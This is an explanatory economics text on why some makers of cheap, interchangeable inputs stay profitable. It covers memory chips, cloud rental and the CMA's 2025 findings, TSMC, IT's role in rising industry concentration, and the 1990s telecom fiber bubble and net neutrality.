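Having three sellers did not end the slumps. Micron lost $5.8 billion on sales of $15.5 billion in its 2023 financial year. But when demand from AI data centers exceeded what factories could make, SK Hynix earned an operating profit of about $49 on every $100 of sales in 2025, a better margin than Intel's or Microsoft's in 1997. Some of this profit came from stacked memory for AI chips, which customers must test and approve in advance and which is harder to replace, but prices of ordinary memory also rose sharply. So profit can return to an interchangeable product, provided that most of its makers have failed and nobody can quickly add a factory.

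### Why renting computers stayed profitable

Amazon began renting out computers by the hour in 2006 through Amazon Web Services (AWS), and Microsoft and Google soon followed. This kind of rental looks like a business with thin margins, because one rented processor does much the same work as another and customers don't need to own a machine. Coyle and Hampton found that cloud prices in Britain, adjusted for the quality of the machines, fell fastest around the end of 2013, when new competition arrived. Prices have fallen more slowly since the mid-2010s.

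In 2024 AWS earned an operating profit of about $37 on every $100 of sales. After a two-year investigation, Britain's Competition and Markets Authority concluded in *Cloud services market investigation* (2025) that AWS and Microsoft had for years earned returns well above their cost of capital. In 2024 each had between 30 and 40 percent of the market for basic cloud services in Britain and the European Economic Area, and Google had between 5 and 10 percent. Even at the low end of these ranges, the index was above 1,800, which counts as highly concentrated. Worldwide, at the end of 2025, AWS had about 28 percent of spending, Microsoft 21 and Google 14, and the index was much lower.

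Narayanan and Kapur name three things that kept cloud companies from being stuck with thin margins: managed services that are hard to leave, fees for taking data out, and agreements that commit customers to spending a certain amount. The CMA's evidence supports the first two but mostly does not support the third.

A managed service is one the cloud company runs for the customer, such as a database. A firm that rents plain computers can switch suppliers fairly easily, but if it has written its programs around AWS's own database, it has to rewrite them to switch. System/360 customers were in much the same position. The CMA found that staff often know only one supplier's system, and that fewer than 1 percent of customers switch each year. Larger customers more often use several suppliers, but usually spend most of their money with one.

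The exit fees are high compared with what it costs to move data. AWS has charged 9 cents per gigabyte sent to the internet, falling to 5 cents for very large amounts. The lowest wholesale price Boudreau gives for internet capacity is $0.03 a month per megabit per second. At a third of capacity, a one-megabit connection carries about 100 gigabytes a month, so each gigabyte costs about 0.03 cents. AWS's fee is more than a hundred times that, though the wholesale price excludes the cost of a cloud company's own network. The CMA found that these fees burden small customers and those with a lot of stored data most, and give suppliers less reason to compete for each other's customers.

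Under a committed-spending agreement, a customer might promise to spend $10 million over three years in return for a discount. The CMA found these agreements widespread but concluded that they did not harm competition, because a rival could still profitably offer a better deal. The CMA saw the companies' own records, so its finding deserves more weight than the general argument. Such an agreement may still lock in a customer who has already signed.

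Large suppliers have other advantages. A newcomer has to pay for data centers and servers before it has customers, and it could recover little of that money if it failed. Bigger suppliers also have lower average costs, and customers like to find many services in one place.

Microsoft has another advantage, similar to the one American Steel and Wire used to squeeze small nail makers. Many firms run Microsoft software, such as Windows Server, on rented computers. The CMA found that AWS and Google sometimes paid Microsoft more for this software than Microsoft charged its own cloud customers. Customers who already owned licenses usually could not use them on a rival's cloud. AWS and Google passed on at least some of the extra cost, which made their services look more expensive.

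The CMA illustrated what this might cost. British customers spent £10.5 billion on cloud services in 2024. If prices were 5 percent higher than in a competitive market, they would be overpaying by about £500 million a year. The CMA did not estimate the actual overcharge, and it found that some prices had risen while others had fallen.

The 2025 report recommended considering AWS and Microsoft for "strategic market status", which would let the CMA set binding rules for them. Instead, in March 2026 the CMA accepted voluntary promises from both companies to lower exit fees and make it easier to use several clouds (Steptoe, *UK Competition and Markets Authority accepts voluntary commitments*, 2026). When it reviewed the results in October, it thought the two companies had cut their fees but not done enough (Stanciuc, *UK watchdog says AWS and Microsoft must do more*, 2026). The same day it proposed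 giving Microsoft the special status for its business software. The European Union has gone further on fees. From January 2027, its Data Act bans charges for switching.

### TSMC

TSMC (Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company) opened in 1987 to make chips that other companies had designed. At the time, most chip companies ran their own factories, and a designer without one had to rent time from a potential competitor. TSMC promised not to sell chips of its own, so a company could enter the chip business without a factory. Thousands did, including Apple's chip division and Nvidia, the main supplier of AI chips.

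As factories became more expensive, companies that had owned them gave them up and became TSMC's customers. AMD separated its factories into a new company, GlobalFoundries, in 2009. GlobalFoundries stopped trying to make the most advanced chips in 2018 because it did not expect enough orders to pay for the equipment. Intel's delays then left TSMC ahead of everyone. TSMC now makes about 90 percent of the most advanced logic chips and has about 70 percent of all contract chipmaking by sales, compared with Samsung's 7 percent. In 2025 its operating profit was about 51 percent of sales.

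Here the maker of the input kept its market power even as the cost per calculation fell. Its factories are hard to match, and its customers would find it expensive to leave. Engineers design an advanced chip around one company's manufacturing process, so moving to Samsung means redoing much of the work, which often takes a year and many millions of dollars. Customers also have to trust that the new factory will produce enough working chips.

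TSMC has power over its customers but does not fully control who may buy its chips, because it depends on American software and equipment. In 2020 the United States used that dependence to stop TSMC from making chips for Huawei, the Chinese electronics company. Huawei had been one of TSMC's largest customers, and no other factory open to Huawei could make chips as advanced.

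## Cheap computing in the firms that use it

Chipmakers and cloud companies sold to businesses of every kind, including grocers, banks and airlines. In the 1980s some researchers expected cheap computing to shrink the largest of these customers, and early data seemed to support this. Most later studies found that cheap computing helped large firms take a bigger share of sales.

### The prediction that large firms would shrink

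*Electronic Markets and Electronic Hierarchies* (Malone, Yates and Benjamin, 1986) compares buying from outside suppliers with making the same thing in-house, under a company's own managers. Outside suppliers usually have lower production costs because they serve many customers. But buying takes more coordination, since the company has to find suppliers, compare them and guard against being cheated. Coordination costs the most when the product is custom-made or hard to describe.

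Malone and colleagues, who published their full argument in 1987, concluded that information technology would move activity out of firms and into markets. Suppose a part costs $10 to make in-house plus $1 of managers' time, while a supplier charges $8 and dealing with the supplier costs $4. The company makes the part itself, for $11 instead of $12. If computers halve the coordination costs, to $0.50 and $2, making the part costs $10.50 and buying it costs $10, so the company starts buying.

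Malone and colleagues' main example was airline booking. Computer reservation systems doubled the share of bookings made through travel agents, from 35 to 70 percent. United Airlines' system at first let agents book only United flights. American Airlines responded with a system that listed every airline's flights but put its own at the top, and United did the same. Other airlines and a federal regulator eventually forced both companies to remove the bias. Malone and colleagues expected many other industries to end up with neutral markets in the same way.

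United and American still charged their competitors a significant fee for the service, so two large firms controlled the new market. Online retail later developed similarly. Independent sellers supply most of the items people buy on Amazon's site, but they pay Amazon to sell there. In 2022 Amazon promised European regulators that it would treat those sellers' offers the same as its own.

Brynjolfsson, Malone and colleagues (1991), in *Does Information Technology Lead to Smaller Firms?*, tested the prediction on American industries. They compared each industry's IT equipment with four measures of firm size, including employees per firm and sales per firm. Industries that invested more in IT had smaller firms on average in later years. In the version they published in 1994, the drop in firm size was largest two to three years after the investment.

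Average sales per firm can fall while the largest firms gain market share. Suppose ten firms each sell $100 million of goods, and some years later one firm sells $710 million and 29 others sell $10 million each. Average sales per firm have fallen from $100 million to $33 million, while the largest firm's share of the market has risen from 10 to 71 percent. The early finding could therefore be correct even if computers mainly helped the leading firms.

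### Software as a fixed cost

A program costs about the same to write whether a company uses it in one store or a thousand. Suppose a stock-control system costs a retailer $10 million a year and reduces its other costs by 2 percent of sales.

| | Retailer with $100 million of sales | Retailer with $5 billion of sales |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of the system as a share of sales | 10% | 0.2% |
| Saving on other costs | $2 million | $100 million |
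| Gain after paying for the system | −$8 million | $90 million |

A retailer needs sales of $500 million to break even on the system, so the small retailer does without it. The large one gains an amount equal to 1.8 percent of its sales, which it can keep as profit or use to undercut the small one.

Cheaper computing can narrow this gap. If the same system costs $1 million a year, the small retailer installs it too and gains 1 percent of its sales, while the large one gains about 2 percent. The large retailer's advantage falls from 1.8 percentage points to about 1.

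But the large retailer can also build a better system. If $10 million now buys one that saves 4 percent of sales, the large retailer gains a net 3.8 percent. The small retailer would still lose money on the better system, so its gain stays at 1 percent and the gap widens to 2.8 points.

American companies seem to have responded to cheap computing by building more of their own software. Companies outside the software business spent $19 billion on it in 1985 and now spend more than $240 billion a year, according to *Innovation faces huge obstacles from big tech* in Becker's Hospital Review. Large firms account for most of the increase.

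A small firm can avoid the fixed cost by renting software from a company that sells it to thousands of others. If the small retailer could rent the original system for half a percent of its sales, it would gain 1.5 percent. Large firms therefore get their most lasting advantage from software they write for themselves and do not share.

### Evidence that IT helped the largest firms

*Industry Concentration and Information Technology* (Bessen 2020) found a strong link between proprietary IT and rising concentration in American industries. The top four firms in each industry gained disproportionately. But firms might write more software because they are already large, in which case software would not explain their growth.

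To deal with this, Bessen used the share of an industry's workers who sit down to work. These workers are more likely to use computers, so industries with many of them tended to adopt IT early, whether or not a few firms dominated. With this method, Bessen estimated that proprietary IT accounted for most of the rise in concentration. But industries with many desk workers differ in other ways too. Banking, for example, became more concentrated when governments lifted restrictions on banks operating in several states, and some of that change could appear in Bessen's estimate as an effect of software.

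Erik Brynjolfsson, who had led the early study of firm size, returned to the question with Jin and colleagues in *Information Technology, Firm Size, and Industrial Concentration* (2023), which followed about 5,000 American firms. More IT led to higher sales and more concentrated markets, but its effect on employment was smaller and less clear. The study used the same method as Bessen, based on sedentary jobs, so any flaw in that method would affect both studies.

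In their explanation, IT lets a firm copy the routines of its best site to all the others, which a business with only one site cannot do. Suppose a chain's best branch serves a customer for $4 and its average branch for $5. Software that spreads the best branch's schedules and ordering to every branch could cut the chain's average cost by up to a fifth.

In a 2020 paper, the economist David Autor and colleagues called the leading companies "superstar firms." They used American census records from 1982 to 2012 and found that concentration rose in all six broad sectors they studied. In manufacturing, the average share of an industry's four largest firms rose from 38 to 43 percent. They suggested that customers could compare sellers more easily and so shifted their business toward the most productive ones.

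Labor's share of income fell most in the industries where concentration rose most. This can happen even if no firm changes how it pays its workers. Suppose a superstar firm pays out 50 percent of its income in wages and its rivals pay out 70 percent. If the superstar grows from 20 to 60 percent of the industry's income, labor's share drops from 66 to 58 percent. Autor and colleagues found that most of the decline came from this kind of shift toward firms with lower labor shares.

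Lashkari, Bauer and Boussard (2019), in *Information Technology and Returns to Scale*, used records of hardware and software investment for all French firms. They found that within an industry, larger firms used IT more intensively. A fixed cost alone does not explain this pattern, because it would produce the opposite one, as in the retailer example, where the small retailer spends 1 percent of its sales on software and the large one spends 0.2 percent.

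Lashkari and colleagues argue that IT is especially useful for solving the organizational problems that come with size. The head of a 500-store chain, for example, needs a system to find out what is on the shelves, which the owner of a single shop can see directly. If they are right, cheaper IT helps large firms more than small ones, even when every firm can buy it. But the pattern they find in France is a correlation, and they rely on a model to explain it.

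Leading firms also seem to have become harder to displace. By Bessen's figures, which Enterprise quotes, the chance that a top-four firm would lose that rank within four years fell from over 20 percent to about 10 percent. In the Capitalisn't podcast episode *Why software actually slows innovation*, Bessen said that productive firms grow more slowly in industries where the dominant firms invest heavily in proprietary IT and other intangible assets. The leaders may simply be very good at what they do, but competition protects customers less if no rival can catch up.

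### National and local concentration

In the average American retail industry, the four largest firms had 30 percent of the market in the 1990s and more than 40 percent in the 2010s, according to ProMarket. These are national figures, but people do much of their shopping near home. Esteban Rossi-Hansberg and colleagues found that concentration rose nationally and fell locally, and they attributed the difference to large firms opening in new places.

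Suppose 100 towns of equal size each have one hardware store, each with a different owner. The Herfindahl-Hirschman index is 10,000 in every town and 100 nationally. A chain then opens a store in every town and takes half the sales. The index falls to 5,000 in each town and rises to 2,525 nationally. If the chain later drives the old stores out of business, the index will be 10,000 in every town and nationally.

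Economists disagree about how common each outcome has been. Rossi-Hansberg and colleagues found that when an industry's largest firm opened in a new place, local concentration fell and stayed lower for years. They used a commercial database of business locations that some economists consider unreliable for small firms. Dominic Smith and Sergio Ocampo used census records of the products each store sold, and found that local concentration in retail rose almost in parallel with national concentration.

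Benkard, Yurukoglu and Zhang (2021) measured concentration from 1994 to 2019 in narrow markets, grouping products by how consumers use them. Kwon and colleagues cite it as part of the evidence that concentration in individual product markets has not risen in recent decades. Large firms can expand by entering one another's product markets, which raises their share of the whole economy and gives buyers more choice.

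A firm's national size is also a poor guide to its local market power. Ma, Zhang and Zimmermann (2026), in *Business Concentration around the World*, give the example of a fairly small rental company that has almost a monopoly in Hyde Park, a Chicago neighborhood. They think it probably has more market power than most Walmart or Starbucks stores.

### Whether markups have risen

The rise in American markups that Jan De Loecker and colleagues estimated depends on which costs are treated as varying with output. They treated the cost of goods sold, which includes materials and production workers' wages, as variable, and selling and administrative expenses, such as marketing and head-office salaries, as fixed. The economist James Traina argued that selling and administrative expenses are not necessarily fixed, because a company that sells more often needs more salespeople and support staff.

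This choice matters a great deal when companies replace workers with software. Suppose a company has sales of $100 million, spends $70 million on the goods it sells, and spends $15 million on overhead. If automating some of the work cuts the cost of its goods to $60 million and raises its overhead to $25 million, its profit stays at $15 million.

The formula that Collard-Wexler and De Loecker used for steel multiplies β by sales and divides by the variable cost. If only the cost of goods is variable and β is 0.85, the company's markup rises from 1.21 to 1.42. If overhead is also variable and β for the combined costs is 0.95, the markup is 1.12 in both years. Traina included overhead and found that the markups of public companies had risen only modestly.

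Neither treatment is right for every expense. A company pays for a program once, while its sales commissions rise with every order. Some of the increase in measured markups probably reflects real fixed costs. In the example of the two retailers, if the large one kept its prices unchanged after installing its $10 million system, its markup would rise by about 2 percent. A tenth of the extra margin would cover the cost of the system, and the rest would be profit.

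De Loecker and colleagues found that the increase came mostly from firms with high markups, while the markup of the median firm hardly changed. That is consistent with superstar firms gaining market power, but proprietary software would also raise the measured markups of the firms that spent most on it.

### A century of rising concentration

The century-long rise in concentration that Kwon and colleagues found began long before computers were cheap. They measured it using tables that the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) has published since 1918. The tables group corporations by size and give the total assets, sales or income of each group, but do not identify individual companies.

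One way to estimate the share of the top 1 percent is to add up size groups, starting with the largest. If there are 10,000 corporations, the top 1 percent is 100. If the largest group has 60 members and the next has 200, the estimate includes all of the first group and a fifth of the second. Kwon and colleagues mainly used a more elaborate method, fitting a curve to the groups, but the results were nearly identical.

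The top 1 percent of corporations held 70 percent of corporate assets in 1931 and 97 percent in 2018. Their share of sales rose from 60 percent in 1959 to 80 percent in 2018. Sales are probably a better measure of who produces things, because assets include banks' loans and investments. But the IRS reported companies by assets for longer and in more detail, so the comparison between sectors uses assets.

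| Average share of assets held by the top 1 percent | 1930s | 1950s | 1970s | 1990s | 2010s |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manufacturing | 67% | 70% | 85% | 91% | 95% |
| Mining | 54% | 59% | 78% | 89% | 93% |
| Services | 46% | 46% | 57% | 80% | 87% |
| Retail and wholesale | 49% | 44% | 54% | 74% | 86% |
| Construction | 42% | 34% | 43% | 49% | 63% |

The United States had about 463,000 corporations in 1930 and 5.8 million in 2010, so the top 1 percent grew from about 4,600 companies to 58,000. Many tiny new corporations could have raised the top 1 percent's share by adding companies to that group without adding much to the total. Kwon and colleagues checked for this by comparing the top 1 percent with the top 10 percent, and by looking at a fixed number of the largest companies. The share of the largest companies still rose.

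Profits did not rise in step with concentration. Corporate profit as a share of sales collapsed in the Great Depression, recovered in the 1940s, drifted down until the 1980s and then rose slightly. The top 1 percent of companies were more profitable than the rest, but the difference did not change noticeably over the century. Existing estimates also show no rise in markups before the 1980s, when concentration had already been rising for half a century.

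In a 2022 version of their paper, Kwon and colleagues found that the top 1 percent of firms gained more in industries where IT and research took up a growing share of investment. Those industries also tended to increase their output faster. A monopoly would normally hold output down, so the faster growth fits better with large firms having lower costs. In a later version, they also found that concentration was higher in industries with higher fixed operating costs.

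The link between rising concentration and investment in IT and research is weaker among narrow industries than among broad sectors. In broad sectors where the share of investment going to IT and research rose by 10 percentage points more than in others over twenty years, the share of assets held by the top 1 percent of firms rose by about 2.7 points more. Among narrower industries the difference was only about 0.7 points, and IT and research explained roughly 1 percent of the variation in how much concentration changed. Errors in the government's investment data may have hidden part of the effect.

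This evidence also does not show that cheap inputs caused the rise in concentration. Kwon and colleagues measured how much industries spent on technology, not the price of computing, which fell for all of them. Large firms may also spend more on IT because they are large, or report their spending more fully. To test this, Kwon and colleagues used patents for especially influential inventions, and found that industries with more of them generally became more concentrated. That suggests technology mattered, but the patent evidence comes mainly from manufacturing, mining and a few other sectors, and covers many kinds of invention, not only computing.

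Something else may have caused both changes. Kwon and colleagues point out that hotel chains grew partly because people traveled farther and wanted a room they could rely on, and that the chains then needed more IT. Restaurants started to become more concentrated around the 1960s, when few of them could have used a computer.

The timing also fits poorly with electricity as the main cause in manufacturing. Factories had largely switched to electric motors by 1929, but the top 1 percent's share of manufacturing assets rose only 3 points between the 1930s and the 1950s, and then 15 points by the 1970s. In other records, the hundred largest manufacturers' share of assets rose from about 20 percent in 1909 to more than 50 percent by the 1970s, so electricity may have contributed to an earlier part of the rise.

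Trade and antitrust policy do not explain the whole pattern either. Manufacturing became more concentrated before American trade expanded much. Neither the Department of Justice's antitrust budget nor the number of cases it filed was significantly related to concentration across the economy. Enforcement may still have mattered in particular markets. In a summary of the published paper, Kwon and colleagues wrote that establishing causes is "inevitably challenging".

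Oxford Analytica's *More concentration, less dynamism may dampen US growth* reports that economists at New York University blame weak competition policy for the recent rise in American concentration. They argued that technology could not be the explanation because Europe had not seen a similar rise. Ma and colleagues found a longer rise on both continents. In the United States, Germany, France, Austria, Switzerland and Denmark, the top 1 percent of firms typically made about half of all sales in the 1950s and about 80 percent by the 2010s. A purely American cause is therefore unlikely for the long rise, though policy could still explain some of the changes in particular industries after 1980.

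Employment did not become more concentrated in most of these countries. The 1 percent of firms with the most workers employed roughly half of all workers throughout the twentieth century. In France their share fell from nearly 65 percent around 1970 to about 55 percent in 2020, according to NBER's *Long-Run Evolution of the Size Distribution of Businesses*. Ma and colleagues suggest that large manufacturers expanded by automating, so their sales grew faster than their workforces. In retail and wholesale, however, the largest firms' share of jobs rose almost as much as their share of sales. Retailers may have had less work that machines could do, so a chain that opened more stores also had to hire more people.

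## Bandwidth: overbuilding ruined the carriers and served the large websites

Chains that ran the same software in hundreds of stores also needed a cheap way to move data between those stores. Bandwidth is the amount of data a connection can carry each second, usually measured in megabits (millions of bits). Long-distance carriers sell it wholesale to internet providers, websites and other large users. In the late 1990s, more than a dozen companies built or leased national networks in the United States to sell bandwidth, and most were bankrupt by the end of 2002.

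### More capacity without more digging

An optical fiber is a strand of glass that carries data as pulses of laser light. Wavelength-division multiplexing sends many colors of light down one strand at once, and each color, or channel, carries its own data. According to Optica, the professional society for optics, the technique reached the market in 1996, when the equipment maker Ciena fitted 16 channels onto one strand. By 2002 a fully equipped strand could carry 80 channels of 10 gigabits (10,000 megabits) a second each.

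The owner of a cable could therefore add capacity by changing the lasers and receivers at the ends and the amplifiers along the way. This is much cheaper than digging to lay new cable, which IEEE Spectrum says costs more than $500,000 a kilometer in a city. It also reports that researchers in London sent 178 terabits (178 million megabits) a second through a kind of fiber on sale since 2007. That is more than 200 times what the best-equipped strands carried in 2002.

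A carrier had a large fixed cost, which it could not recover once it had dug the trench, and a marginal cost close to zero. These are the usual conditions for a price war.

### Nineteen national networks

The long-distance market had been open to competition since the breakup of AT&T in 1984. The Telecommunications Act of 1996 let local and long-distance companies into each other's businesses and required the local phone companies to open their networks to competitors. Starr (2002) describes in *The Great Telecom Implosion* how capital poured into the industry after the Act passed.

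*Excessive(?) Entry of National Telecom Networks, 1990-2001* (Hogendorn, 2004) uses company filings and network maps to work out who built what. Many networks included routes that the company had not dug itself. Instead, it leased fiber strands or empty pipe along another company's route, usually for 20 years, or swapped such leases with other companies. Between 1996 and 2001, the route miles claimed by the national networks rose from about 104,000 to 396,000, while the miles they owned rose only from about 101,000 to 211,000. Global Crossing, one of the best-known new carriers, owned none of its 20,000 American miles.

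Leasing changed the industry's structure more than digging did. Counting all the miles each network could use, owned or leased, the Herfindahl-Hirschman index of market concentration fell from 2,529 in 1996 to 674 in 2001. Counting only owned miles, it fell to 1,234. Hogendorn blames the ruinous competition on the companies' willingness to lease routes to one another, and concludes that they did not dig too many. Each lease earned the owner some cash but often created a new competitor on the same route.

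### The claim that traffic doubled every 100 days

Investors believed there would be enough traffic for everyone. In 1998 the US Commerce Department reported that internet traffic was doubling every 100 days. In *Wildly Optimistic Data Drove Telecoms to Build Fiber Glut* (2002), the Wall Street Journal's Dreazen found that the department's only source was WorldCom, whose subsidiary UUNet ran one of the largest internet networks. People familiar with the matter said UUNet had routinely counted its capacity as traffic. WorldCom denied intending to mislead anyone.

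Andrew Odlyzko, a mathematician then at AT&T, showed that internet traffic could not have kept doubling every three months, as was claimed. Traffic growing at that rate increases 16-fold in a year and about 17 million-fold in six. Odlyzko calculated in *Internet growth* that if traffic had grown that fast from its known level at the end of 1994, each of the world's internet users would have been moving about 1.5 megabits a second around the clock by the end of 2000. Most of them had modems with a top speed of 0.028 megabits a second and used them for less than an hour a day. Traffic did double every three or four months in 1995 and 1996, but since then it had only about doubled each year.

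The other possibility was that limited capacity was holding traffic back. Odlyzko checked this with the records of SWITCH, the Swiss academic network, whose link to the United States was badly congested in late 1998. When SWITCH tripled the link's capacity, traffic rose briefly and then returned to its usual growth of about 88 percent a year.

Internet traffic was also a small part of what long-distance networks carried. Odlyzko's slides *What caused the telecom crash* give the makeup of the American networks at the end of 1997. The last column below projects the growth rates forward four years.

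| Use | Share of bandwidth, end of 1997 | Growth per year | Size at end of 2001 (1997 total = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internet | 10% | 100% | 160 |
| Companies' private data lines | 45% | 40% | 173 |
| Voice calls | 45% | 10% | 66 |
| Total | 100% | | 399 |

Demand therefore grew about fourfold, which is also Odlyzko's figure. Over the same four years, the length of long-distance fiber in the United States grew fivefold and the amount each strand could carry grew 100-fold, so potential capacity rose about 500-fold. Anyone who believed the 100-day claim would have expected internet traffic to grow about 25,000-fold and total demand about 2,500-fold, and so would have thought the industry was building too little.

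In June 2001 the Deseret News reported that 95 percent of the fiber was idle, and Dreazen put the share in use a year later at 2.7 percent. Laser Focus World cites Odlyzko's estimate that all American internet backbone traffic in late 2002 averaged about 300 gigabits a second, which would have filled less than half of one fully equipped strand. These figures overstate the waste, because a company that has paid for a trench can add strands cheaply, so it makes sense to lay extra. But with so much fiber idle, nobody could charge much for a strand.

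The false statistic was not the only cause of the crash. *The rise and fall of the 90's telecom bubble*, a message by a consultant in the later lawsuits, describes an undersea carrier, apparently Global Crossing, whose business plan assumed that traffic would double each year, which was about right. The company also assumed that competitors would have trouble getting undersea fiber, cable-laying ships and permits, but the competitors got all three, partly because they believed the more extravagant forecast.

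### Falling prices and bankruptcies

According to Dreazen, bandwidth prices fell by an average of 65 percent in each of the two years before September 2002. If a carrier's traffic doubled in a year while its price fell that much, its revenue dropped by 30 percent. In an example from the phone company IDT, reported by the Deseret News, a ten-year contract for a line that could carry nearly 600 calls cost $12 million in 1999 and $1.8 million two years later.

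Some carriers hid the problem by selling each other the use of parts of their networks and reporting the sales as revenue. In Starr's example, two companies each book $150 million, and the industry looks $300 million larger although no customer has bought anything.

Global Crossing filed for bankruptcy in January 2002 with about $12 billion of debt. WorldCom followed on July 21 with the largest bankruptcy in American history until then. By late September, Dreazen put its accounting irregularities at more than $7.4 billion. Starr counted 23 telecom bankruptcies and half a million lost jobs in two years. Odlyzko pointed out that the industry's total revenue from customers was still growing. The worst losses fell on long-distance carriers, their equipment makers and their lenders.

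The cables kept working after their owners failed, as the nail mills had. A Singapore company, ST Telemedia, bought 61.5 percent of the reorganized Global Crossing for $250 million. With most of its debt gone, Global Crossing could sell at prices that would have ruined it before. A few firms gradually bought up the carriers. Verizon bought what was left of WorldCom, and Level 3, now part of Lumen, took over several failed carriers and eventually Global Crossing.

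Prices kept falling even with fewer sellers. The table shows the monthly price per megabit per second of internet transit, the service that connects a network to the rest of the internet.

| Year | Price | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| 1998 | $1,200 | Typical US price |
| 2000 | $675 | Typical US price |
| 2002 | $200 | Typical US price |
| 2005 | $75 | Typical US price |
| 2008 | $12 | Typical US price |
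| 2010 | $5 | Typical US price |
| 2015 | $1.00 | Median London price |
| 2025 | $0.05 | Lowest price in the most competitive cities |
| 2026 | $0.03 | Lowest price in the most competitive cities |

The American prices come from DrPeering, the London price from ISPreview's *The Falling Cost of International Internet Data Transit and its Impact* (2015), the 2025 price from TeleGeography's *The State of the Network* (2026), and the last price from Boudreau. The final two rows somewhat exaggerate the fall because they give the best offers rather than typical prices. Buyers of large connections in the main American and European cities more often paid about $0.08 in 2026.

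Prices for long-distance lines depend on how many cables serve a route. TeleGeography found that the price of a 100-gigabit channel fell 11 percent a year on average between 2021 and 2024. It fell 25 percent a year between Miami and São Paulo, where carriers were expecting a large new cable, and only 2 percent a year between Marseille and Singapore, where attacks on ships in the Red Sea and disputes over permits had delayed new cables.

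### What websites did with cheap transit

At the transit prices in the table, delivering an hour of good-quality video (about 2 gigabytes) over a connection that was a third full on average would have cost about $22 in 1998 and about 22 cents in 2008. It now costs less than a tenth of a cent. YouTube, Netflix's streaming service and rented cloud computers all appeared between 2005 and 2007 and would have made little sense at 1998 prices.

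*Internet Inter-Domain Traffic* (Labovitz, Iekel-Johnson and colleagues, 2010) measured how traffic shifted between July 2007 and July 2009, using data from the routers of 110 networks. The data covered more than a quarter of the traffic between networks. In 2007 the 150 largest sources sent 30 percent of that traffic. Two years later, 150 of the internet's roughly 30,000 networks sent more than half. Google's share rose from about 1 percent to more than 5 percent.

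Part of Google's gain came from moving the videos of YouTube, which it had bought in 2006, from other companies' networks to its own. The study's sample also leaned toward large networks in North America and Europe. But the movement of traffic away from the old carriers is hard to doubt. Ten or twelve carriers had once connected all the other networks, and by 2009 most traffic went directly from large websites and their hosting companies to the networks that served homes. Google had moved most of its video and search traffic off the carriers and onto its own fiber, and 65 percent of the networks in the study connected to Google directly.

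A direct connection is mostly a fixed cost, so it suits a large sender. Suppose one costs $5,000 a month. At the transit price of 2008, it pays for itself once a site sends about 420 megabits a second, enough for about 80 people watching video at once. At a transit price of three cents, the site needs about 33,000 viewers at once. The real change is smaller because the equipment has become cheaper too, but falling transit prices still narrowed the cost advantage of a private network, and a small website can now reach the world for very little. Once delivery was cheap for everybody, the large websites pulled ahead mainly through things that were harder to match, such as an audience, a stock of videos or an advertising system, rather than through lower bandwidth costs.

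The large companies also took over much of the long-distance network. According to TeleGeography, internet carriers still used most of the world's international bandwidth in 2016. By 2024, content and cloud companies, chiefly Google, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon, used almost three-quarters of it, and at least 80 percent on the routes across the Atlantic and the Pacific and within Asia. This measure includes data that a company moves between its own data centers, so it can't be compared directly with Labovitz's figures.

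These companies now pay for cables as well. TeleGeography expects new undersea cables entering service between 2025 and 2027 to cost more than $14 billion, with Google and Meta leading many of the largest projects. Their spending has probably helped other buyers so far. After Google's Equiano cable opened along the west coast of Africa, the price of a channel between Johannesburg and London fell 15 percent a year. Busy routes have many other cables, so an owner that refused to sell capacity would have little effect. A cable's owner has more control over a poorer country with few other connections.

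### The connection to the home

Long-distance fiber ends at a city, and a different company usually owns the line to each house. Odlyzko (2002) observed in *Roxane Googin's predictions and the telecom world* that the local phone companies came through the crash almost unscathed because they still had an effective monopoly on those lines.

Local phone networks, like electric ones, are close to a natural monopoly. By Starr's account, three in five American towns with more than 5,000 people had two rival phone systems in 1904, and customers of one could not call customers of the other. AT&T then absorbed or outlasted most of its rivals and accepted regulation as a monopoly. The 1996 Act required phone companies to lease their wires to competitors, to avoid the need for a second set. Some phone companies went to court to delay this, and several of the new competitors, including Covad, NorthPoint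 and Winstar, went bankrupt in 2001. By late 2002 competitors had about 10 percent of local phone service.

Cable television companies provided more lasting competition because they already had a wire to most homes. That left many American households with two choices for fast internet service, and some with one. A Benton Institute analysis, summarized in Briefly's *2025 average price for internet increases due to new multi-gig offerings*, found that the price of a mid-speed home plan fell 28.9 percent after inflation between 2020 and 2025, or about 7 percent a year. The transit prices TeleGeography tracks fell 12 percent a year from 2022 to 2025 before inflation, so the inflation-adjusted gap is wider than those two rates suggest. Some of the gap reflects wages, poles and trenches, which do not get cheaper the way lasers do. Since about 2022, phone companies' new fiber lines and wireless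 home service have weakened cable companies' hold by taking their customers.

The company that owns the last stretch of network into the home can charge both the household and the websites it visits. Suppose a video service earns $3 a month from each viewer after its other costs, and a cable company serves a million of those viewers. The cable company could ask for as much as $3 million a month to deliver the videos properly, because the service has no other way to reach them. This is true even if a second company serves the same street, since each household usually buys from only one. DrPeering's *Why do Internet Transit Prices Drop?* mentions the argument that such networks have no reason to lower their price for direct connections, even while transit gets cheaper.

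A cable company's power over video services is limited because it would lose some customers if they could not watch Netflix. This gives large video services bargaining power that small ones mostly lack. In early 2014, after months of poor picture quality for Comcast customers, Netflix agreed to pay Comcast for a direct connection.

### Net neutrality

Net neutrality is the principle that an internet provider should treat all lawful traffic alike. The rules that the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) adopted in 2015 barred providers from blocking or slowing websites and from charging them for faster delivery. According to Kshirsagar, the dispute was about whether carriers could favor their own services or demand payments from the companies that used their lines. Supporters feared that without the rules, new websites would have to pay to reach customers who were already paying the provider.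 Providers answered that they had rarely done such things and that the rules would discourage them from building faster networks. The rules did not clearly allow or forbid payments like Netflix's, which the FCC said it would review case by case.

The legal question was whether broadband counts as a telecommunications service, like telephone calls, which the FCC may regulate closely. The commission said yes in 2015, no in 2017 and yes again in April 2024. In January 2025 a federal appeals court ruled that the law did not allow the 2024 decision and struck down the net-neutrality rules. The groups defending the rules decided that August not to appeal to the Supreme Court. The ruling left the United States with no federal rules, and the FCC probably cannot restore them unless Congress passes a new law. California and several other states have their own.

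### Whether builders always lose

The economist Carlota Perez argued in *Technological Revolutions and Financial Capital* (2002) that booms like this one are a regular stage in the spread of a major technology. In what Perez calls the installation period, investors pour money into new infrastructure, build too much and lose heavily in a crash. In the deployment period that follows, the rest of the economy learns to use what they built. Narayanan and Kapur call it a paradox that the builders rarely survive to capture the value they create. Long-distance fiber fits this pattern well. Kshirsagar notes that much of the fiber from the 1990s is still in use, whereas AI chips wear out or fall behind within a few years.

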